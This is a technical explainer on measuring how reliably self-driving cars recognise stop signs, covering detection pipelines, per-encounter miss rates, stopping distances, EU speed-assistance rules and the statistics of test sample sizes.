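# Showing that a driving-perception task, such as recognising stop signs, is reliable across driving conditions

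## What recognising a stop sign involves, and why a high test score does not settle it

Traffic sign recognition is the software that finds and interprets road signs in the view of a car's sensors. It is one of the car's perception tasks, each of which covers one thing the car must recognise, such as a pedestrian, a lane marking or a stop sign. Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, describe a range from cars that only display the sign on the dashboard to cars that respond to it themselves.

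A stop sign should be easy to recognise compared with other signs, because it has a strong colour and a unique shape. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015), in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, observed that the American version is identical to the one in the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most European road signs. The right response, stopping at the line, is also simple. But the car has to cope with signs that stand in fog or behind a hedge, swing out from the side of a school bus, or are held by a road worker.

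### From camera image to brakes

A camera records a series of still images, or frames. The test car that Møgelmose and colleagues used recorded about 15 a second. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), who built a sign-recognition system at the chip company Qualcomm, report in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* that a sign 200 metres away fills only about 10 by 10 pixels of a frame.

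Recognising a sign starts with detection, in which a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures, draws a box around each patch of the frame that looks like a sign. Classification then identifies the sign in the box as, for example, a stop sign, a give way sign or a speed limit. Many networks do both at once. The network gives each answer a confidence score, and engineers choose the threshold below which the software ignores an answer. A lower threshold lets through more real signs but also more mistakes.

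A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same physical sign across frames. If the software instead treated every detection as a new sign, Møgelmose and colleagues pointed out, it would overwhelm the driver, human or automated, with notifications. Tracking also gives the classifier several views of each sign. It is difficult because common trackers assume a steady speed across the image, whereas a sign grows and moves outwards faster and faster as the car approaches. On a set of drives that Lazar and colleagues chose for their difficulty, the detector alone found 73% of the signs. Two standard trackers reduced that to 68% and 69%, apparently because they lost track of distant signs. A tracker that allowed for acceleration, and for changes in acceleration, reached 74% and made fewer false reports than the detector alone.

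The car must then decide whether the sign applies to it. A stop sign at the end of a side road may be clearly visible from the main road but not apply to traffic there. Lazar and colleagues tested a geometric rule that keeps a sign only if it lies within 5 metres of the nearest lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. The rule kept 89% of the signs that applied to the car, but only 64% of the signs it kept were relevant. A better detector would not recover the 11% of relevant signs that the rule discarded. The same problem arises with traffic lights, and the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists determining their relevance as a separate research task.

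The last step is the planner, the software that sets the car's path and speed. It receives something like "stop sign, applies to us, 60 metres ahead" and begins to brake. All the earlier steps have to finish while the car still has room to stop, so identifying the sign correctly five metres before the line is usually too late. The car needs more room at higher speeds and on wet roads.

### Where lidar and maps help

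Many cars have other sensors besides cameras. One is lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures their return to find the distance and shape of whatever they hit. Lidar is well suited to detecting signs because their faces have a coating that reflects light back towards its source. The back of a sign has no such coating, so lidar also helps to tell a sign that faces the car from one that faces away.

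Adding lidar to the camera gave Lazar and colleagues a real but modest gain, raising average precision from 0.62 to 0.65, with the largest improvement on signs that looked small. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more signs, makes fewer false reports and places its boxes more accurately. Few lidar pulses land on a distant sign, and a detector that had to place signs in three dimensions scored 0.68 within 50 metres but 0.20 between 150 and 200 metres. Both sensors fail in fog because the droplets wash out the camera image and scatter the laser light. Radar works better in fog, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company's account of its own system, describes reading signs as a job for the cameras.

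If a stored map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can prepare to stop there even when its sensors cannot detect the sign in thick fog. Waymo treats its detailed maps as an additional input that is especially useful in poor visibility. It says the maps also free the onboard computer to focus on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Tesla tells owners in the manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that its system relies mainly on cameras and is more accurate with the latest map.

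A car can't rely on its map for temporary stop signs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, mentions those that appear near road works and school buses. It adds that map updates lag behind changes on the road, and that a car slightly wrong about its own position may look for a sign in the wrong place. Maps can also omit permanent signs. An older Tesla manual, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, warned that the newest map did not include every stop sign and that the car might ignore a junction hidden from its cameras by a tree or a large vehicle. A map reduces how often the cameras must detect a sign unaided, but the remaining cases include some of the hardest.

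### Who is there to catch a miss

How much a missed sign matters depends on who is driving. The engineering body SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the car drives within set limits without anyone at the wheel. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was still a Level 2 system, while Waymo ran Level 4 cars inside mapped areas. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system does not make the car autonomous and needs a fully attentive driver who is ready to act at once.

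A supervised Tesla runs a stop sign only if the software misses it and the driver fails to brake. A car without a driver lacks that second safeguard. The software can also err by reporting a stop sign where there is none. The car may then brake for no reason that anyone behind it can see, which Vassilev and colleagues call phantom braking.

### Separate detectors and end-to-end systems

The chain described above fits a modular design, in which one program recognises signs and passes its findings to another that plans. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end system, a single network that takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug", but said that writing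 human values into code had proved very difficult. The British company Wayve also trains a single model for the whole driving task.

Waymo's vice-president of onboard software told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that view because it has spent more than 15 years on its own approach, but its design does leave more to inspect than a single end-to-end system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its model end to end but also has it output explicit objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. A separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it.

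In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025), a separate recogniser writes a short notice for each sign it finds and passes it to a language model that drives the car. When several signs are in view, stop signs take priority over speed limits.

The system's design determines what a tester can measure. A separate detector leaves a record of the frames in which it reported a stop sign, which the tester can compare with the road. A pure end-to-end network may leave no such record. The tester then sees only whether the car stopped, and it may have stopped because the car in front did. The car must still recognise stop signs, though, and Tesla still tells owners that the system depends on the cameras' ability to detect them.

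### Counting successes and failures

To score a detector, a tester needs the ground truth, a record of what was really there. Usually people make it by looking through the recordings and marking every sign. Two measures then describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real signs that the system found: signs found ÷ (signs found + signs missed).
- Precision is the share of its reports that were correct: correct reports ÷ (correct reports + false reports).

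A test score depends on what is counted. Most published scores count frames, or objects within frames. A driver would count encounters. An encounter is one approach to one stop sign, from the moment the sign could first be seen until the car reaches the stop line. A miss is an encounter in which the system does not steadily recognise the sign while the car can still stop in time. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of encounters. A false alarm is a report of a stop sign where none applies to the car.

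Results counted per frame can differ greatly from results counted per encounter. The table gives invented counts for two systems that each encounter 1,000 stop signs, with every sign in view for 60 frames.

| Invented counts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frames with a stop sign in view | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Frames in which the system reports it | 57,000 | 57,000 |
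| Frames in which it does not | 3,000 (3 scattered frames in every encounter) | 3,000 (all 60 frames in 50 encounters) |
| Frames with a false report | 600 | 600 |
| Recall, by frame | 95% | 95% |
| Precision, by frame | 99% | 99% |
| Misses | 0 | 50 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 5% |

Both systems have the same recall by frame (57,000 ÷ 60,000) and the same precision (57,000 ÷ 57,600), so those scores can't distinguish them. But A's missed frames are scattered, and its tracker can bridge the gaps, while B approaches 50 stop signs without ever reporting them. If the target were, purely as an illustration, at most one miss in 10,000 encounters, B's miss rate would be 500 times the limit. The false reports are ambiguous in the same way, because 600 bad frames could be 600 harmless flickers or ten phantom signs that each last for 60 frames.

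Lazar and colleagues report that their complete system failed to find 0.49% of signs in more than 2,500 hours of driving across over 60 countries. This figure covers signs of every type and doesn't measure whether the system found each sign in time or judged correctly that it applied. It also leaves out any sign that neither the annotator nor the software noticed. The rate was lowest at night, at 0.17%, but Lazar and colleagues warn that distant signs are harder for people to verify in the dark.

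### What an average leaves out

The system needs to recognise stop signs reliably across its operational design domain (ODD), which means the roads, weather, light and traffic in which it is meant to work. Depending on the company, that might be a single city without snow or every public road in a country. A benchmark score is an average over the pictures that somebody happened to collect, which may not resemble the domain.

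Møgelmose and colleagues filmed the new material for their dataset in and around San Diego in the spring of 2014, mostly in dry weather, and advised anyone interested in bad weather to look elsewhere. A perfect score on this dataset would not show that a system can recognise stop signs in fog.

Larger collections narrow the gap but do not close it. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, gathered more than a million sign images from around the world, in 454 categories. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 92.6% of the test images. Its accuracy was 87.7% on very small images, like those of distant signs, and 83.8% on the rarest categories. When whole datasets and regions were excluded from training, accuracy on some of them fell to around 85%. The task was also easier than recognising signs while driving, because the images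 were already cropped to the sign and the classifier did not have to find it in a street scene.

Lazar and colleagues saw a steeper fall with full scenes. They trained a detector on a public European dataset, where it reached an average precision of 0.55, and then ran it on Qualcomm's recordings, where it scored 0.38. Both datasets came from identical sets of sensors, so the researchers attributed the drop to what was in the recordings. Training on Qualcomm's own data raised the score to 0.65. The drop could not have been predicted from the first score alone.

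An average can also hide a complete failure in one condition. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 encounters with stop signs take place in fog at dusk, and that the system misses all ten but recognises every other sign. It then recognises 99.9% of stop signs overall but none in fog at dusk, and it would score 100% on a test set with no images from those conditions.

Supporting the larger claim is therefore difficult for three reasons. First, the acceptable miss rate is so low that even a system that exceeds it may miss no signs in a test of ordinary size. Second, conditions such as fog, low sun, a wet road and a half-hidden sign occur together as well as singly, and there will be hardly any recordings of some combinations. Third, a recognition error causes harm only if it affects what the car does. Losing a sign for one frame may change nothing, while recognising it half a second late can carry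 the car over the stop line.

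## Defining the task, a failure and the failure rate that can be accepted

The claim that a system "recognises stop signs reliably" is too vague to test. Two engineers could watch the same recording and disagree about whether a sign dangling from its post counted, whether the system recognised it soon enough, and whether one such failure in a thousand was acceptable. These questions need answers before the test drives begin, because after seeing the results it is tempting to choose definitions that exclude the failures.

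### Which signs the car must obey

Traffic law settles most cases, but it varies by country and by American state, so each list applies to only one operational design domain. The table shows the start of an invented list for public roads in one state.

| What the cameras see | Does it count? | What the definition has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent sign facing the car's lane | Yes | Nothing |
| Temporary sign at road works | Yes | It counts even if no map shows it |
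| Sign held by a road worker | Yes, while the stop face points at the car | When the worker turns it round, the duty ends |
| Stop arm on a school bus | Yes, once it swings out | Which directions of traffic must stop |
| Sign at the end of a side road, seen from the main road | No | A report of it is a false alarm |
| Sign that a road crew has covered | No | The same |
| Picture of a stop sign on a billboard or lorry | No | The same |
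| Faded, bent or sprayed sign | Yes, if a driver would still recognise it | Who judges that |
| Sign behind a hedge until the last moment | Yes | Report these encounters separately as well |

The rows for things that do not count matter as much as the others, because early speed-limit readers picked up trailer stickers, billboard advertisements and signs meant for other roads, according to the Czech motoring report *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* from Auto.cz.

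An encounter is harder to define when the sign can move. A permanent sign is there for the whole approach, but the stop arm on a school bus can swing out when the car is ten metres away, too late for any system to stop from 30 mph. The tester can start such an encounter when the arm begins to move, and count it only if the car still had room to stop at that moment. This exclusion should not cover a permanent sign hidden by a hedge, because a car that slowed down for a junction with a blocked view, or had the sign on its map, might still have stopped in time. There may also be no painted line beside a bus, so the definition has to name a stopping point, such as a fixed distance short of the bus.

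### Who decides the doubtful cases

Some signs will not fit any row of the list, however long it is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers systems that read speed limits, sets out a procedure for such signs. The tester excludes a sign if foliage or a parked vehicle partly covers it, or if it clearly faces the wrong way. The tester also excludes a sign placed so ambiguously that a "normal driver" on that road for the first time would be unsure whether it applied. The technical service, which tests vehicles for the approval authority, must check and agree each of these ambiguous cases.

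The normal driver on a first visit is a sensible standard for stop signs too. The procedure's rule for restoring excluded stretches of road is less suitable, because it can only raise the score. The manufacturer can ask to have a stretch put back if the system read the excluded sign correctly, while the stretches it got wrong stay out.

Excluding doubtful signs has a large effect when the target is strict. Suppose a system encounters 10,000 stop signs, of which 100 are doubtful, and misses one clear sign and five doubtful ones. Its miss rate is 1 in 9,900 if the doubtful signs are excluded, almost exactly the illustrative target of 1 in 10,000, but 6 in 10,000 if they are included. People who have not seen the system's output should therefore decide which signs to exclude, and the tester should publish the miss rate both with and without those signs.

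### Human sight as the reference

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a more systematic way to decide which image changes the software should handle. They argued that if a change does not affect what people recognise in an image, it should not affect what the software recognises either. For a program to check this, they first had to measure how much change people tolerate.

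Hu and colleagues took photographs with and without cars and altered them in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and changes of brightness. They scored each altered picture from 0 to 1 by how much it had visibly deteriorated from the original. About 2,000 people then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and said whether each contained a car. For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the score at which people's answers became significantly worse, which was 0.84 for frost. They therefore require a system to be at least as accurate on frosted images scoring up to 0.84 as it is on the originals.

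A second requirement is that the system gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not the answer is right. Checking this needs no ground truth, so it is useful for unlabelled recordings.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the shortfalls were often small. ResNet50, for example, correctly classified 99.57% of the original images and 99.07% of the frosted ones. That half-point drop means 50 more errors per 10,000 images, which is a lot compared with a target of one missed sign in 10,000 encounters, even allowing for the many images in each encounter.

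The idea applies to stop signs more readily than the numbers do. Hu and colleagues tested car recognition in single still pictures, whereas a driver watches a sign grow for several seconds. None of their eight changes to the pictures put a branch in front of the object or moved the object further away. Their thresholds are also specific to one collection of images; on a second, with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61. A company that changed its cameras or moved to a different region might need a new experiment, though showing 5,000 pictures for a fifth of a second each takes less than 17 minutes of viewing time.

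A more basic limitation is that the requirement is relative. It compares accuracy on altered pictures with accuracy on the originals, and sets no minimum for either. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier that gets one of three original pictures right and a third of the altered ones meets the accuracy requirement. A stop-sign detector that was equally bad in sunshine and frost would also meet it. Engineers can use human sight to help decide which encounters to count, but they need a separate limit on how many of those the system may miss.

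The system should not be excused for missing a stop sign just because people couldn't see it either. When fog hides a sign from everyone, there is still traffic on the other road. An operator of driverless cars has to either keep them out of such fog or count each hidden sign they encounter as a miss.

### When recognition comes too late

To judge whether recognition came in time, the tester needs the car's stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues calculate it by adding the distance the car covers before it starts to brake to the distance it covers while braking:

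**stopping distance = (speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6) + (speed² ÷ (250 × friction))**

Speed is in kilometres per hour, reaction time in seconds and the result in metres. Dividing by 3.6 converts the speed to metres per second. Friction describes the grip between tyre and road. Vassilev and colleagues give values of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Because speed is squared in the second part, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

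At 30 mph (about 48.3 km/h), a car with a reaction time of one second travels 13.4 metres before braking. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, it needs another 12.4 metres to stop, for a total of 25.84 metres. On wet asphalt with a coefficient of 0.25, the braking distance triples to 37.3 metres and the total is 50.72 metres. First recognising a stop sign at 40 metres is therefore a success on the dry road but a failure on the wet one, where the car can no longer stop in time.

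The formula assumes that the tyres use all the available grip, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the stop as comfortable. On the dry road, using all the grip means decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking. Under the European speed rule, systems that slow a speeding car may decelerate it by no more than 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car needs about 43 metres to stop from 30 mph. The table extends the calculation to higher speeds, keeping the reaction time at one second.

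| Speed | Dry road, full braking (friction 0.75) | Wet road, full braking (friction 0.25) | Dry road, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 26 m | 51 m | 43 m |
| 45 mph | 48 m | 104 m | 88 m |
| 60 mph | 77 m | 176 m | 147 m |

At 176 metres, a sign would fill only about 11 by 11 pixels in the recordings of Lazar and colleagues. The definition has to include how hard the car is assumed to brake, because this can determine whether a system passes. Full braking gives the last point at which a stop is physically possible. For everyday driving, with other cars behind, gentler braking gives a better deadline.

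Reaction time needs the same care. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's automated cars in California, with a wide spread. At 30 mph, a car travels another 1.3 metres with each extra tenth of a second. Reaction time includes the time the software takes to recognise the sign. If the tester records when the software outputs its answer, recognition is already complete, and only planning and the brakes' delay remain. A system will look worse than it is if recognition time is counted twice, and better if it is left out.

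The distance also needs a defined start and end. Vassilev and colleagues measure to the sign, but the car has to stop before its front bumper crosses the line, which may be several metres before the sign. The speed should be the car's actual speed during the encounter, since a car that has already slowed for the junction has more time.

The system must also keep recognising the sign until the car has stopped. In simulation, Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors side by side and required their average confidence to reach 0.75 before the stopping distance and to stay at least that high as the car came closer. They warn that a sudden drop could lead the planning software to abandon braking halfway. In a car with a tracker, the tester should apply this condition to the tracker's output. A workable rule, again only an illustration, is that the sign must be present at the deadline and must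 not then disappear for more than 0.2 seconds at a time until the car has stopped. At 15 frames a second, that allows three lost frames in a row, during which a car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres.

### From injuries to an acceptable miss rate

The illustrative target of one miss in 10,000 encounters has so far come from nowhere. A tester can derive such a number by starting from the harm that people are willing to accept and following the steps by which a missed sign leads to an injury:

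**injuries per mile = signs per mile × miss rate × chance that nothing else catches the miss × chance of a conflict × chance of injury**

A supervising driver, a map, or another part of the software that detects the junction may catch a miss. A conflict means that another road user is in the way when the car runs the sign. The last factor is the chance that somebody is hurt in such a conflict. Each chance applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier steps.

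Suppose, with invented values throughout, that there is one stop sign per mile, that nothing else catches one miss in ten, that one uncaught miss in a hundred meets another road user, and that one such conflict in ten injures someone. Suppose also that the limit is one injury in 100 million miles, or 10⁻⁸ per mile. Then:

**miss rate = 10⁻⁸ ÷ (1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000**

In whole numbers, the cars encounter 100 million stop signs over 100 million miles and miss 10,000 of them. In 1,000 of those cases nothing else intervenes, in 10 there is a conflict, and in one somebody is hurt.

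If nothing else ever catches a miss, the second factor rises from 0.1 to 1 and the acceptable miss rate falls to 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A detector that is just good enough with an attentive driver could therefore miss ten times too many signs without one. In a suburb with five stop signs per mile, the acceptable miss rate with an attentive driver would also fall, to 1 in 50,000.

An input that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. Injuries may be the easiest input to agree on, because accident records exist. The chance that nothing else catches a miss is much harder to estimate, and it is also the input that people are most tempted to guess, by assuming that the backup works.

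Averages can mislead here as well. Suppose fog makes up 1% of encounters, and the system misses 50 in 10,000 signs in fog and about 0.5 in 10,000 elsewhere. The overall miss rate is then 1 in 10,000, which is on target. But if fog also disables the backup that would have caught the miss, the second factor is 1 in fog, and expected injuries are five and a half times the limit. Multiplying overall averages is safe only when the things that cause misses don't also disable the backup.

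The limit of 10⁻⁸ is a choice rather than an engineering result. Stop signs are only one of the things a car can fail to recognise, so the limit has to be low enough that the rate of all failures combined is still acceptable.

### Setting the detection threshold

A company whose detector misses too many signs can lower the confidence threshold, but this causes more false alarms. For example, a red advertisement that scores 0.4 is rejected at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.3 it is accepted as a stop sign and the car brakes for it.

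Vassilev and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.75 partly to avoid false alarms, which can make a car behave erratically. The threshold is demanding because, if one of the five detectors misses the sign entirely, the other four have to average about 0.94 to reach it. They note that values from 0.70 to 0.80 are common in research, but they do not offer theirs as a universal safety benchmark.

False alarms can also cause harm. They can happen anywhere, so it makes sense to count them per mile rather than per encounter with a sign. Suppose that one false alarm in a thousand leads to a rear-end collision and that one such collision in ten injures someone. The next table combines these invented values with the earlier ones for an invented detector.

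| Threshold | Misses per 10,000 encounters | False alarms per 10,000 miles | Injuries per 100 million miles from misses | Injuries per 100 million miles from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

Of the thresholds in the table, 0.5 does the least harm, and it just meets the target for misses. But if the limit of one injury per 100 million miles covers both misses and false alarms, the total at this threshold is three times the limit. This company needs a better detector. It could also accept a sign only after detecting it in several frames in a row, which removes brief false alarms, but a car at 30 mph travels 4.5 metres in the time it takes to collect five frames at 15 frames a second.

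Some false reports are easy to filter out because they are impossible. FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* describes road tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, in which cars displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which is legal on British roads. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani wants software to discard such readings, because a misread limit can make a car with adaptive cruise control brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Fewer false reports of stop signs can be filtered out this way, because even on a fast rural road, where a stop sign looks out of place, a road worker may be holding one.

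A testable claim therefore needs a limit for both kinds of error. An illustrative version might read:

> On public roads in the named city, by day and night and in any weather in which the operator lets the car drive, the system misses a stop sign on the attached list in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. A miss is an encounter in which the system has not recognised the sign by the time the car reaches its stopping distance for its actual speed and the state of the road, or loses the sign afterwards for more than 0.2 seconds. False alarms make the car brake at most once in 100,000 miles. Three people who have not seen the system's output decide doubtful cases.

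### A legal requirement for reading speed limits

Law-makers have already set a reliability requirement for a related task. Intelligent speed assistance shows drivers the current speed limit and either warns them when they exceed it or holds the car back. The EU has required it on every new car since 2024 (Auto Express, *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*). Annex I of Regulation 2021/1958 sets out the technical requirements.

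On a test drive on public roads, the system must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance. It must also reach at least 80% on each of three types of road: urban roads, non-urban roads, and a group made up of motorways, expressways and dual carriageways. This second requirement prevents a manufacturer from using long stretches of motorway to make up for poor results in towns. The drive is 400 kilometres long, with at least a quarter on each type of road and at least 15% in darkness. The tester may stop after 300 kilometres if the score has settled.

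A separate test checks that the car can read speed-limit signs that are missing from its map. The technical service puts out at least three different signs, and the system has to show each limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign.

The requirement covers only mild conditions. It applies to signs that the car can see clearly for at least a second, and it excludes damaged or covered signs, blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow. A system that passes has therefore shown very little about how it performs when stop signs are hard to recognise.

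One drive cannot represent the whole EU, so the manufacturer must also supply documents that describe the system's design, sensors and any map data, and set out the evidence that it works in every member state. The manufacturer must identify difficult situations in those countries and analyse how the system meets the requirement in them. If the system uses a map, the manufacturer must assess whether the data are reliable enough across the Union. The technical service then judges whether these steps were reasonable and adequate. The manufacturer must also ensure that the performance lasts for at least 14 years after the car was built.

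An amendment in 2023 left Annex I unchanged. The European Commission's *Berichtigung der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) 2021/1958 der Kommission* (2025) corrected the regulation in November 2025. In December 2025, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) put forward changes to the parent regulation to simplify vehicle requirements and tests. A manufacturer should check the current text before relying on these figures.

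A share of distance makes some sense for a speed warning. A limit applies along a whole stretch of road, and a display that is wrong for 5 kilometres does more damage than one that is wrong for 50 metres. The driver also remains responsible for the speed. But the measure gives little weight to the moments when the limit changes. Thatcham drove three cars for more than 4,500 miles and scored them both ways, by distance and by whether they showed the correct limit each time it changed. Auto Express reports the results:

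| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG would clear the legal threshold for total distance although it got about one change in four wrong.

Scoring stop-sign recognition by share of distance would be close to meaningless. On a road with one stop sign per mile, where each sign matters for the last 50 metres before the line, a system that never reported a stop sign would be correct for 97% of the distance and would pass a 90% test. The two-second allowance would be just as unsuitable, because a car at 30 mph covers 27 metres in that time. It could run the stop sign and cross the junction, and the system would still have recognised the sign within the time allowed.

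Scoring by change of speed limit is much closer to counting encounters. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90% on that measure, and only the BMW reached it. At the BMW's rate, a car would miss 970 of every 10,000 stop signs.

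## How many stop signs a test needs

A system that misses 970 of every 10,000 stop signs has less than a 5% chance of passing 30 signs without a miss, so a short test would very likely catch it. A system that misses 2 in 10,000, twice the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000, has an 82% chance of passing 1,000 signs without a miss. A perfect score on 1,000 signs is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the limit.

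### When the system misses nothing

Let p be the miss rate, and suppose for now that what happens at one sign has no bearing on the next. The system then recognises one sign with probability 1 − p, and n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a perfect run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

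**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives almost the same answers. At one stop sign per mile, 29,956 encounters take about 30,000 miles of driving. Ten test cars could cover that in a month at 100 miles a day each.

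Statisticians describe such a result as 95% confidence, meaning that a system worse than the limit would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean the system has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

The encounters have to be a fair sample of those the system will meet in use. If the tester seeks out hard cases, the results need to be weighted to reflect how often those cases occur in use. A separate claim about fog needs its own sample of encounters in fog.

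### When it misses one or two

A single miss does not prove that the system is over the limit, but it weakens the result. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the RAND Corporation of how far self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate their safety, give the general formula. For k misses in N encounters:

**confidence = 1 − sum over i from 0 to k of [N! ÷ (i! × (N − i)!)] × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ × pⁱ**

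The sum is the chance that a system with miss rate p would miss k signs or fewer. With no misses, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

| Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate after 29,956 encounters | Encounters needed to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | about 63,000 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. Suppose a company plans for 29,956 encounters with no misses, sees one, and extends the test to 47,400 encounters, where one miss is allowed. A system exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the company would also accept two misses in 63,000 encounters, that chance rises to 9.4%.

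The zero-miss test also fails many good systems. A system that misses 1 sign in 20,000, half the limit, has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 29,956 encounters. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. With about 170,000 encounters and up to ten misses allowed, a system at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing, but a system with half that miss rate passes about three times in four.

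### Passing the same sign again

Test cars tend to drive the same roads repeatedly, and a second pass of a sign adds less evidence than a new sign would. If the system recognised a sign this morning, it will probably recognise it this afternoon, on the same post and against the same background. Suppose the cars make 300,000 passes of 3,000 signs, 100 passes each, without a miss. This would put the miss rate below 1 in 100,000 if every pass were independent, but because the passes repeat the same signs, they support a weaker claim.

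Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They divide the number of interviews by a design effect, which for m passes of each sign is:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation**

When misses are rare, the correlation is roughly the chance that a system will miss a sign on one pass if it missed the same sign on another. If the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 300,000 passes are equivalent to about 5,940 independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 5 in 10,000, which is 50 times the limit calculated by assuming independent passes and five times the illustrative target.

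A simple model gives the same number. Suppose most signs are easy, a few are hard, and the system misses a hard sign on half of its passes. After 100 passes, a hard sign is almost certain to have caused a miss. The test found no misses among 3,000 signs, so with 95% confidence fewer than 1 sign in 1,000 is hard, which puts the miss rate below half of that, or 5 in 10,000. Other patterns of misses with the same correlation can give a different limit, so the design effect shows roughly how large the problem is but doesn't correct for it exactly.

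| Assumed correlation | Independent encounters that 300,000 passes are worth | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 151,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 27,500 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 5,940 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 10 in 10,000 |

A tester cannot measure the correlation from a test with no misses, because there are none to compare. They can estimate it from an older version of the software that did miss signs, or be cautious and count each sign once.

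Driving past new signs provides far more evidence than driving past the same ones again. If results from the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, a test needs at least 15,000 different signs to provide as much evidence as 29,956 independent encounters, however often the cars pass each sign.

Encounters can also be related through shared conditions. One foggy morning affects every sign on the route, and a dirty lens affects every sign until somebody cleans it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to the common practice of modelling a recognition system with one overall failure probability and independent trials, because its performance depends strongly on the situation. They split the operational design domain into situations and assume a constant failure rate only within each. This accounts for differences between situations, but 100 passes of one sign in clear daylight still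 test only that sign.

### When the ground truth is wrong

The calculations so far also assumed that the ground truth is correct. Suppose people labelled 100,000 encounters and got 0.5% of them wrong, for example by marking a sign that belongs to a side road or one that a road crew had covered. The system rightly reports nothing in these 500 cases, but the comparison with the labels counts each as a miss. If the true miss rate is 0.01%, there are also about 10 real misses. The apparent miss rate is then 0.51%, about 50 times the true one, and only one disagreement in 51 is a real miss.

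The usual remedy is adjudication, in which reviewers look again at every disagreement and decide which side was right. This is practical here, since three reviewers each spending two minutes on 510 recordings would take 51 hours in total. But the reviewers must be very accurate. If they mistake 2% of the 500 labelling errors for real misses, they add 10 false misses and double the measured miss rate.

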